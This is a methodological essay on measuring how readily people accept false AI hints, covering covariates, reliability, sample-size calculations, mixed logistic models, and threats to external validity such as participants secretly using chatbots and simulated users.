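A covariate is a variable that researchers hold constant statistically so that it doesn't distort a comparison. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure, or exaggerates the effect if the mediator works in the opposite direction.

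The study by Tamura and colleagues shows how much adjusting for other variables can change the estimated age difference. In the switch dilemma, older people's odds of reversing were about 2.1 times those of younger people, based on the raw percentages. In the regression, which adjusts for confidence, prior use, trust and other variables, the ratio is 4.6. Older people were 0.84 points more confident on average, and more confident people were less likely to reverse. Comparing equally confident people therefore raises the ratio, to about 3.4 when confidence is the only adjustment. Adjusting for prior use accounts for much of the remaining increase.

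The figure of 2.1 describes which age group changed its mind more. The figure of 4.6 compares older and younger people with the same confidence and the same experience of language models, but hardly anyone in the study fits that comparison. The smaller figure is therefore the better starting point for judging whether older users need more protection.

Adjusting for IQ doesn't solve the problem either, because IQ compares people with others of their own age. The two groups had similar average IQs (119 and 116), but on the block design subtest, a timed puzzle, the younger group averaged 59 points and the older group 38.

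In the flood experiment, the estimated effect of AI literacy holds trust constant. But people who rated themselves as more literate trusted the assistant less, and people who trusted it less followed it less. If literacy caused the lower trust, its total effect includes this indirect effect, and the increase is from 50% to about 57% instead of 59%. But trust was measured after the decision, so the decision may have affected trust rather than the reverse.

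The table applies the same reasoning to a study that asks whether need for cognition predicts susceptibility.

| Measure | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | It may affect both need for cognition and acceptance, and neither can change it |
| Education, prior knowledge, tested AI literacy, trust before the task, initial confidence | Report results with and without | People who enjoy thinking may have learned more, and trust AI or themselves differently as a result |
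| Time spent on a hint, thoughts about it, checking it | No | This is how need for cognition should work |
| Trust after the task | No | The hints may have changed it |

The choice of covariates depends on the research question. When researchers study whether trust makes people susceptible, it is sensible to adjust for tested literacy and prior knowledge, because both can shape trust before the quiz begins. If they are studying whether older people are more susceptible, they should leave both out of the main estimate, because either could help explain an age difference. They can then add them one at a time to see which might explain the difference.

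## Sample size, reliability and analysis

Covariates such as need for cognition, trust and age can predict susceptibility only to the extent that it is a lasting difference between people, so that those who accept false hints today also tend to accept them next week. We can't tell from a single answer whether a player who gave the hinted answer, Mercury, tends to go along with AI or just found that hint plausible that evening.

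### Strong effects can rank people badly

Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks people. To estimate split-half reliability, a researcher divides each person's trials into two sets, such as odd- and even-numbered ones, and checks whether the same people score high on both. Retest reliability compares scores from different days. Someone who is tired may accept hints consistently for an hour and behave differently a week later, so high split-half reliability doesn't guarantee high retest reliability.

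Experimenters also use "reliable" in a different sense, for an effect that appears in nearly every study. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students twice, about three weeks apart, on seven standard tasks. One was the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word's ink and slow down if the word names another colour. Many Labs 3, the project that failed to find the need-for-cognition interaction, found this slowdown in every attempt. But the size of each student's slowdown had a retest reliability of only 0.60 in one group of Hedge's students and 0.66 in another, where 1 means perfect consistency. In a task with large letters made of small ones, students as a group responded faster to the large letters. The size of each student's advantage had a reliability of zero, although with 40 students the true figure could be as high as 0.29.

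The usual formula for retest reliability explains how this can happen:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

If a false hint raised everyone's chance of saying Mercury by exactly 24 points, even a modest experiment would detect the effect. But the effect would have zero variance between people, so no one would be more susceptible than anyone else. *Reliability and statistical power* similarly points out that a small sample can be enough to detect an effect even when the effect ranks people unreliably.

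Susceptibility has a further problem because it is a difference between two rates, as are discrimination and the gap between strong and weak hints. Subtracting one rate from another removes much of what is stable about a person and keeps the error in both. If the two rates vary equally and each has reliability *r*, and the correlation between them is *c*, then

reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

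If two rates each have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. In one of the tasks that Hedge and colleagues used, students reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows. Their reaction times had a reliability of 0.74 when all the arrows pointed the same way and 0.66 when they didn't, but the difference between those times had a reliability of 0.40.

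Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified versions of such tasks measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials, although a hint study of similar length would still require each participant to read many hints.

### How many hints each person needs

The Spearman–Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), also gives the reliability of a person's average over *k* trials, where *r* is the correlation between single trials. Suppose the correlation is 0.1, so that accepting one hint only weakly predicts accepting another.

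| Hints per person | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 / 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2.0 / 2.9 | 0.69 |
| 36 | 3.6 / 4.5 | 0.80 |

Most studies of AI advice use few trials per person. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advisor contradicted each person only three times. At the same correlation, a score based on three trials has a reliability of 0.25. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, 462 working adults judged six times which of two countries had more inhabitants, and an AI always recommended the country they had not chosen. It could mislead them only when their first answer was right, which a pilot suggests happened about four times per person. That would give a reliability of 0.31. Researchers can use these designs to compare group averages, but most of the variation between individual scores is noise.

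A quiz has to include more hints than the table suggests, because a hint that agrees with the first answer can't produce a switch. Suppose people get half of the four-option questions right, half of the hints are true, and false hints name a wrong option at random. True hints then contradict the first answer 50% of the time and false ones about 83% of the time, so 30 hints provide about 20 chances to switch.

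### Is susceptibility to AI advice stable?

Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, come close to reporting the reliability we need. They had 780 employees in Türkiye solve 24 workplace problems, each before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, which was wrong half the time. The number of correct final answers had an alpha of 0.88. Alpha measures how well the items in a test agree, and is roughly the average of all split-half reliabilities. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.88 over 24 problems corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between single problems.

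However, this score measured accuracy, not susceptibility. Employees who were good at such problems would score well with or without advice. The score also doesn't reflect a general willingness to accept advice, which helps on 12 problems and hurts on the other 12. This may be why trust in AI was practically uncorrelated with the score (r = −0.007). And since employees took the whole test in one session, the alpha doesn't measure whether they would have ranked the same way a week later.

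Research on human advisers gives some reason to doubt that susceptibility to advice is stable over time. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024), 39 adults in Switzerland predicted the outcomes of lotteries in two sessions, two weeks apart. On each of the 153 trials per session, they saw the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes misleading. How often a person followed the adviser had a retest reliability below 0.5, despite the large number of trials.

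Part of the inconsistency is measurement noise. To estimate how much, Karvelis and colleagues simulated people who followed the same rules every time. The measure of how quickly people changed their view of the adviser had a reliability of 0.96 in the simulation but below 0.5 in the real participants, so most of its inconsistency seems to come from changes in the people. Mood, motivation and energy are plausible causes, but the researchers didn't record them.

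People also followed the adviser more in the second session than in the first. Karvelis and colleagues suggest that participants may have been less worried about deception by then, and recommend comparing the second and third sessions instead. In a retest of hints, people could follow hints less in the second session if researchers reveal after the first that some were false, so it is better to explain this after the final session.

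Within a single session, people can look much more consistent. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the weights that 50 people gave to different pieces of human advice had an alpha of 0.85. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the Swiss study, but a high alpha from one session isn't proof of a lasting trait. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which used data from over 250 people, concludes that measuring something trait-like may require more than one session.

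None of these studies tested whether the same people accept false AI hints on different days, so a study of susceptibility should retest some of its participants. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) retested a questionnaire after one week and after two, and calculated that a precise estimate of reliability required at least 90 people each time. Around 100 people would also be a sensible target for retesting susceptibility to hints.

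### How many people a study needs

Suppose a new study tries to detect the effect that Jones and colleagues found, a change in acceptance of 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation of need for cognition. Each person gets one hint, and about half of them accept it. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so with *n* people the standard error of the slope is 0.5/√*n*.

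Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a test at the 5% level, the true slope must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. So

0.039 = 2.80 × 0.5/√*n*

*n* = (2.80 × 0.5/0.039)² ≈ 1,290

The elaboration likelihood model's main prediction is harder to test because it concerns the difference between the slopes for strong and weak hints. If half the people get a strong hint and half a weak one, each slope comes from *n*/2 people, and the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 1/√*n*, twice as large as before. Detecting a difference of 3.9 points therefore takes four times as many people, about 5,200. Halving the difference quadruples the number again, to about 20,600.

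Giving each person several hints makes these sample sizes manageable. With *k* hints per person and a correlation of *r* between trials, the number of people needed to detect the overall slope is multiplied by (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. If everyone sees equally many strong and weak hints, the number needed to detect the difference is multiplied by (1 − *r*)/*k*, because each person's general willingness to accept hints cancels out. The table uses *r* = 0.1.

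| Usable hints per person | People needed: overall slope of 3.9 points | Difference of 3.9 points between slopes | Difference of 1.95 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,290 | 5,200 | 20,600 |
| 20 | 190 | 230 | 930 |
| 36 | 160 | 130 | 520 |

The last two columns understate the number of people needed when each person sees repeated hints, because they leave out differences in how people respond to hint quality that aren't due to need for cognition. If responses to two hints of the same quality correlate at 0.1 but responses to a strong and a weak hint correlate at only 0.05, a study with 20 hints per person needs about 360 people to detect the larger difference and 1,450 to detect the smaller one.

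The number of problems matters too. Mizrak and colleagues collected 18,720 decisions on only 24 problems, so one unusual problem could affect a result no matter how many employees answered it. They based their tests on the number of problems and repeated the main analysis 24 times, leaving out a different problem each time.

The 3.9-point estimate may also be too high to plan with. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 6.6, and need for cognition stood out among ten subscales partly because its estimate was large. If the true slope is 2 points, a study needs about 4,900 people with one hint each, or about 710 with 20 hints each.

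### What an unreliable questionnaire hides

Noise in the questionnaire makes a real effect look smaller. If need-for-cognition scores have a reliability of 0.7, 30% of their variance is error, so some people with high scores don't really enjoy thinking more than average. A true slope of 3.9 points per standard deviation then appears as

3.9 × √0.7 ≈ 3.3

and the study with one hint each needs 1,290/0.7, or about 1,840 people. The difference between the slopes for strong and weak hints shrinks in the same proportion.

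Measurement error has presumably already reduced the slope that Jones and colleagues found. If their three-item subscale had a reliability of 0.60, as the Spearman–Brown formula suggests, the true slope would be about 5.0 points. With the full 18-item questionnaire, which has a reliability of 0.9, the observed slope would be about 4.8 points, and detecting it would take about 860 people instead of the 1,290 needed with the subscale. Asking 15 more questions is probably cheaper than recruiting 430 more people.

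When researchers correlate two scores, errors in both weaken the result:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between need for cognition and susceptibility is 0.3. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and a susceptibility score from five hints has a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation would be only 0.15. Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two measures of impulse control, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They caution that the corrected figure is an estimate and depends on how accurately the reliabilities are known.

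### A model for the answers

A mixed logistic model suits these data because it predicts a yes-or-no outcome and allows for repeated answers from the same person and to the same question. Let *p* be the probability that a person switches to the hinted answer when it contradicts their own:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*Q* + *b*₃*N* + *b*₄*C* + *b*₅(*Q* × *N*) + person + question

The left side is the log-odds of switching, which is zero when *p* is 50%.

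| Term | Values | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | constant | How readily an average person switches on an average question |
| *T*, hint truth | ½ if true, −½ if false | Whether people accept true hints more than false ones of the same quality |
| *Q*, hint quality | ½ if strong, −½ if weak | How much more an average person accepts strong hints than weak ones |
| *N*, need for cognition | standard deviations from the mean | Whether people who enjoy thinking accept more or fewer hints overall |
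| *C*, initial confidence | standard deviations from the mean | How much being sure of the first answer reduces switching |
| *Q* × *N* | product of the two | How much more hint quality matters to people who enjoy thinking |
| Person | one value per person | A person's remaining tendency to accept hints |
| Question | one value per question | How tempting the hinted answers to that question are |

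The elaboration likelihood model predicts that *b*₅ is positive. Suppose *b*₂ is 0.4 and *b*₅ is 0.16. Near 50%, this value of *b*₅ corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points between the slopes. A strong reason then multiplies the odds of switching by e^0.4, or 1.49, for someone with average need for cognition, by 1.75 for someone one standard deviation above average, and by 1.27 for someone one standard deviation below.

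Without the person term, the model would treat 20 answers from one person as answers from 20 people, which would make the results look far more certain than they are. For the same reason, the model should also let each person respond differently to hint quality. A *T* × *C* term is also useful because confidence seems to protect right answers more than wrong ones.

This model describes what people do once they have seen a hint. To estimate susceptibility, researchers would add the questions without hints. The outcome would be whether the person chose the false option that the hint named or would have named, and the model would include a term for whether the person saw the hint.

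Complicated models sometimes cannot be fitted reliably. Mizrak and colleagues tried a model with both person and problem terms, but the fitting did not produce stable estimates. Jones and colleagues had to drop the question term from some analyses of small groups. Researchers can find such failures in advance by simulating data from the planned study and fitting the model to it, which also gives a better estimate of power than the formulas above.

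### When nearly everyone accepts or refuses

If almost everyone accepts a hint, no trait can predict who does. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, advisors that had always been right argued for a false answer in 24 of the final conversations and persuaded all but one person (96%).

Very high or low acceptance rates can also create misleading interactions. Suppose trust in AI raises the odds of accepting any hint by half. Acceptance might rise from 50% to 60% for strong hints and from 3% to about 4% for weak ones. In percentage points, trusting people seem to respond more to good reasons, but on the log-odds scale trust has the same effect on both kinds of hint. Researchers should therefore choose the scale for their main test in advance. The choice matters less if they run a pilot and select hints that about 20% to 80% of people accept. Mizrak and colleagues' problems had a similar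 spread, with 18% to 82% of employees answering correctly, and only eight of the 780 employees got everything right or everything wrong.

### Testing many traits

A researcher who tests ten independent traits at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if none of the traits is related to susceptibility. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.5% for ten traits. This raises the required sample from 1,290 people to about 2,190. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, rather than the chance of making any.

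It takes fewer resources to name one main test before collecting data, such as the interaction between hint quality and need for cognition, and treat everything else as exploratory. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan in advance, lets readers check that the researcher kept to it. Jones and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses, but the link with need for cognition was not among them. In a useful precedent, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) named six traits that might change how much a model persuades people, then tested them on 1,523 people who had not been in the pilot.

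The plan should also name the outcome, because researchers have many to choose from. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found studies that measured agreement with the AI, switching, over-reliance, under-reliance, and accuracy after initial disagreement. A researcher who calculates all five and reports the most striking one has had five chances to find an effect. For a study of hints, the plan should also specify the quality rating of every hint, the rules for excluding people, the covariates, and which terms to drop if the statistical model fails.

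### What a null result can show

Suppose a study gives one hint to each of 300 people and estimates a slope of zero between need for cognition and acceptance. The standard error is 0.5/√300, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from −5.7 to 5.7 points per standard deviation. At either end, acceptance rates would differ by about 23 points between people two standard deviations above the mean and people two below it. If the true slope were 3.9 points, a study of this size would have a 27% chance of detecting it.

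The null results of the 2024 quiz game have the same weakness. Wilczyński and colleagues estimated that men and women differed by 7.9 percentage points in how often they rejected false hints (p = .31 after correction). This isn't evidence of a real difference, but the estimate is too large to support a claim that men and women reject false hints equally often.

A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out the people who might differ. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found no effect of age on how much people follow advice, but only one of its studies included adults aged 65 or over. Tests of interactions also need more people than they seem to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, neither trust in language models nor familiarity with them changed how persuasive the model was. With one answer each from 1,523 people, a test of this kind has 80% power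 only for differences of at least about 7 points per standard deviation, although several answers per person would let it detect smaller differences.

To show that a trait hardly matters, researchers must state in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger. If they set that limit at 2 percentage points per standard deviation of the trait and the true effect is zero, they need about 5,400 people with one hint each, or 780 people with 20 hints each, for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger effect.

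Even that would show only that one trait doesn't predict who accepts hints. The person term in the model tests more directly whether everyone is equally vulnerable, because it measures how much people still differ after accounting for the measured traits. If single trials correlate at 0.1 and the average acceptance rate is 50%, people's underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Someone one standard deviation above the mean accepts 66% of hints, and someone one below accepts 34%. A slope of 3.9 points would explain only about 6% of the variance in these rates, so people could differ widely in how readily they accept hints even if no questionnaire predicted it.

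## From study participants to everyday users

Even a large study with reliable measures shows only how people treat hints under its own conditions. Everyday users choose their own questions, decide when to ask for help and usually get true answers. A quiz might raise everyone's acceptance rate 20 percentage points above its everyday level and still rank people correctly, so comparisons between people may apply to daily life even if the rates themselves don't.

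*Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether students accept fewer flawed AI writing suggestions if they have to write down a reason. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, a far higher share than current models produce, so the acceptance rates don't estimate everyday uptake. Only the difference between the groups is meaningful.

The table lists common features of studies, the error each is most likely to cause, and a remedy.

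| Feature of the study | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants of similar age and education | Differences between people look too small | Recruit across the whole range of each trait |
| Warning that hints may mislead | Acceptance looks too low | Show the warning to a random half |
| Nothing at stake | Acceptance of false hints looks too high | Pay a random half for right answers |
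| Everyone gets every hint | Acceptance per hint looks too low, because people who ask tend to know less or trust more | Let a random half choose when to ask |
| Assistant that always disagrees or is often wrong | Acceptance looks too low, if people notice | Vary the share of false hints between groups |
| One short session | Either direction, because trust may grow or shrink with use | Hold several sessions over some weeks |
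| Answers recorded at once | Lasting belief looks too common | Repeat the questions a week later |

### Students and paid participants

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the ages of the psychology undergraduates had a standard deviation of 2.3 years. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,242 Americans whose ages had a standard deviation of 15.8 years. A study of students like these would need about 47 times as many people (15.8/2.3, squared) to estimate an age trend as precisely as a sample like that, and it would still show the trend only among young adults.

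The same applies to need for cognition if students vary less in it than the public does. Suppose the standard deviation of students' scores is 70% of the public's. A slope of 3.9 points per standard deviation in the public would then appear as 2.7 points per standard deviation among students.

Rilla and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Its members vary more in age than students do, but many are experienced with both studies and AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 members for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Their sample underrepresented people with fewer than 100 approved submissions, even compared with Prolific's active members. Someone who has completed hundreds of studies may expect trick questions, and so may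 seem more resistant to false hints than an ordinary user.

### Warnings, stakes and time

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to everyday conditions. The researchers asked a representative UK sample of 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, but two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the advice.

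For comparison, 59.5% of a control group that chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so discussing a personal problem added only about 16 percentage points. Because everyone got the warning, we can't tell how much it reduced acceptance.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept AI advice in studies only because nothing depends on it. But hardly any of the advice was harmful, so the result shows little about whether people would catch a serious error.

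The imaginary donations in Fan and colleagues' charity scenario are a clearer problem. People who agreed to donate gave an average of $63 after the video and $72 after the tutorial, but they were earning $12 an hour, so real donations would surely have been smaller and probably rarer. Real rewards also matter, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer faulty answers when they received a bonus and feedback.

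The delay before a test could change who looks susceptible. If careful thought makes beliefs last longer, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, a thoughtful player may still believe the false figure about Saturn a week later, after a less thoughtful player has forgotten it. An immediate test could therefore exaggerate how much need for cognition protects people from lasting false beliefs. However, the immediate answer is the one that matters for someone who submits a form right after reading the hint.

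### When most hints are true

Experiments often make half of the hints false, a much higher share than people meet in ordinary use. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives an idea of current error rates. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Not counting partial answers, about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

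Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, because it was much readier to admit that it didn't know. It gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right, a figure that the company calls the hallucination rate. If *c* is the share of right answers, then

*c* − 0.11(1 − *c*) = 0.54

which makes *c* about 59%. Carbon was therefore wrong on about 5% of all questions, or 7% of those it answered. Both models would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

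Suppose one person accepts 10 percentage points more false hints than another. In a quiz with 50 true and 50 false hints, that person gives five more wrong answers as a result. If only 7 of 100 hints are false, the difference is 0.7 wrong answers. Suppose the same person also accepts 10 points more of the 93 true hints, or 9.3 more hints. If even one in ten of these corrects a mistake, the more accepting person ends up with more right answers.

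Trust in AI involves the same trade-off. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, people who trusted it more would probably do better overall.

A low error rate is less reassuring if the errors are concentrated in answers that users can't check. Suppose a model gets 2% of 900 common questions wrong and 50% of 100 obscure ones. If users can check 80% of the common answers and 10% of the obscure ones, they can check 73% of all answers but only 29% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because little-known facts also tend to appear less often in a model's training data.

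Users may also not find out that an answer was wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, and that the consequences of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical questions never get a definite answer. Without feedback, an assistant's good general record can lead people to trust it even on questions where it is weak.

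If a study matched everyday error rates, with 7% of hints false, each person would have to read nearly 300 hints to see 20 false ones. Researchers can reduce this reading by running the main study with many false hints and giving only a smaller group a long series of true hints before the first false one. If the same traits predict acceptance in both groups, the main result is more likely to apply to ordinary use. Researchers can also take the false hints from errors that current models make, and give more weight to the common ones when they estimate everyday harm.

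### Models that change before the results appear

OpenAI has deprecated GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first three experiments. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) note that every major provider released new models between the study's data collection in mid-2025 and the end of its analysis. Changes between models can be large. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

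An older study will therefore tend to overstate how often people see false hints. But it could understate how often they accept the ones they see, if newer models produce more convincing arguments for their mistakes.

Researchers should store the exact text of every hint with its question, answer options, source label and pretest ratings, and record the order in which each person saw the hints. A later study could then show new participants both the old hints and hints from a current model, even if the original model is no longer available. If the old hints work as well as before but the new ones work better, the difference is due to the hints rather than a change in people's susceptibility.

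Conversations are harder to preserve, because nobody can repeat them once the model is no longer available. Jones and colleagues published their transcripts and instructions, along with the model's exact version name and temperature setting. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) also recommend testing several wordings of the instructions and several models. They warn that transcripts can reveal who a participant is even without a name, so researchers may have to restrict access.

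### Participants who secretly use AI

Participants who ask a chatbot for answers during a quiz will appear to know a lot and to resist false hints, which makes measured susceptibility too low. Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to do this, so experience with AI could seem to protect people from false hints when it only makes them more likely to cheat.

Sehgal and colleagues measured this behaviour by comparing the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the times of their Prolific submissions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* looked for answers that people had pasted or that contained more text than they had typed. Xu and Malkin looked for repeated pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. They ran the same survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small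 online jobs.

| Study | Sample | Share with suspected or observed AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 712,930 Prolific submissions | 1.0% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 Prolific participants | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 Prolific participants | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 Mechanical Turk participants | 83.7% |

The Prolific figures differ less than they seem. The 8% represents only four people and is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. The 1% comes from more than 127,000 studies of all kinds and excludes help from other chatbots, which three-quarters of the donors used more than once a month. People are probably more tempted to use a chatbot for a quiz than for the average study, since 52% of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. The rate on Mechanical Turk is high enough to rule out using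 the platform for a study of hints.

If 9% of participants secretly looked everything up and never accepted a false hint, a true susceptibility of 24 points would appear as about 22. Cheating could distort comparisons between people more. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that suspected cheaters scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others and answered questionnaires less consistently. In its simulations, undetected cheating at this level shrank effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%.

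AI use is hardest to detect in multiple-choice quizzes, because a player can read the answer in another window and click on it without pasting anything. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's check for AI-written text doesn't cover. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in studies known to forbid AI. Xu and Malkin found that counting window switches flagged honest participants and missed suspected AI users. No one in their Prolific samples admitted to using AI.

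An open question can help identify participants who secretly use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?", 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Researchers can also have some participants take the quiz under supervision. If people who take it at home seem to know much more and accept fewer false hints, secret AI use is one likely reason.

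Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves still seem to be rare. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for them among 5,200 respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses looked automated, but around 16% of the other 400, all from one company, did. Prolific made the detection tool and funded the study.

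Programs that answer surveys may not stay rare, because they have become cheap. Rilla and colleagues tested nine, five of which cost less than five cents per survey, not counting the computer. Every program failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The programs differed most from humans in their written answers, which is another reason to include an open question in a multiple-choice quiz.

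Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) says its newest check caught all five programs in a test and its earlier checks wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine responses. Even an error rate that low matters when cheating is rare. If 1% of responses come from AI and a check with that error rate catches every one, only about 63% of the flagged responses will come from AI. Researchers should therefore report their results with and without flagged participants.

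### Simulated users

Some safety tests avoid recruiting people by having one language model try to persuade another. Fan and colleagues compared their results with one such test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which a model tries to get money out of a simulated user. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57%. In Fan and colleagues' version with people, the chatbot persuaded 32.4% of those who had watched the video instead of taking the tutorial.

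Simulated users may therefore make people look more susceptible than they are. The comparison is rough, because the human group had only about 44 members, giving a 95% interval of about 19% to 46%, and the two tests differed in other ways. But the gap might have been larger if the human participants had been risking real money, which should have made them harder to persuade.

Simulated users are even less suitable for studying differences between people. A model playing someone low in need for cognition relies on what it has learned about such people, which may be a stereotype. Simulated users may also be too similar to each other. When Xu and Malkin compared answers to an open question, they found that suspected AI users' answers were more alike than those of other participants. Researchers can use simulations to find badly worded hints, but they need human participants to learn who accepts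 hints.

### What people think the machine is

Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments overlook users' own ideas about the machine. They draw on transcripts from a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants rejected the chatbot because of what they believed about it. One accused it of treating "anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Others thought that liberals had programmed all chatbots.

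Most experiments assume that everyone sees the chatbot as the same kind of source, but one person may see an expert that has read everything, and another a gullible machine or a company's mouthpiece. Wardle and colleagues warn that researchers could then attribute a result to the arguments when it depends on how participants see the chatbot. They recommend asking participants beforehand how they see it, and studying transcripts and interviews alongside experiments.

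Differences in people's ideas about AI do not undermine the average effect found in a randomised experiment, because random assignment spreads those ideas evenly across the groups. They are a more serious problem for studies of who is susceptible, because a general trust questionnaire may not show why two people respond differently to the label "AI".

The transcripts are weaker evidence about how common or influential such ideas are, because the examples come from people who resisted and the article doesn't count them. Someone who has already decided to reject an argument may also insult the machine as an excuse. Political suspicions probably matter less when the question is about planets. Still, researchers could easily ask participants before the first hint where they think the assistant's answers come from and what could make those answers wrong.

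### Acceptance in ordinary use

The largest field study is *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which analysed conversations that people had shared publicly or donated. In 368,644 cases, a user replied to an answer that they could have checked. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

Some of the people who carried on may have checked the answer elsewhere or ignored it, and the analysis leaves out people who stopped replying, so the 71% figure doesn't show how often people accept what models write. The study also didn't establish which answers were false, so it can't measure susceptibility or discrimination.

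Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned over 70% of the answers. Differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the variation in whether users questioned an answer. Some of this could come from lasting differences between people, but the logs don't show which conversations came from the same person. The subject also mattered. Of conversations about technical help, 14.0% were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that a false sentence in an essay is harder to notice than a faulty computer command, which often fails visibly.

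Everyday answers also contain cues that short hints in a study may lack. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, although a small check suggests that a third of these were misclassified. Only 1.3% contained a web address. A study that used only plain hints would not measure how people respond to phrases like "research shows" when they are given no research to check.

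*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports on 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. In 66 of them, students followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. In another 46, they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. ChatGPT may have made few errors, however, so the comparison doesn't show that students were good at spotting them.

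None of these field studies links a person's traits to the false answers they accept, but Sehgal and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so. Volunteers would fill in the need for cognition questionnaire and donate their chat histories. Independent checkers would then find the false answers and see what each person did next. The histories would not show what happened outside the chat, so researchers would also have to ask volunteers about some answers soon after they read them.
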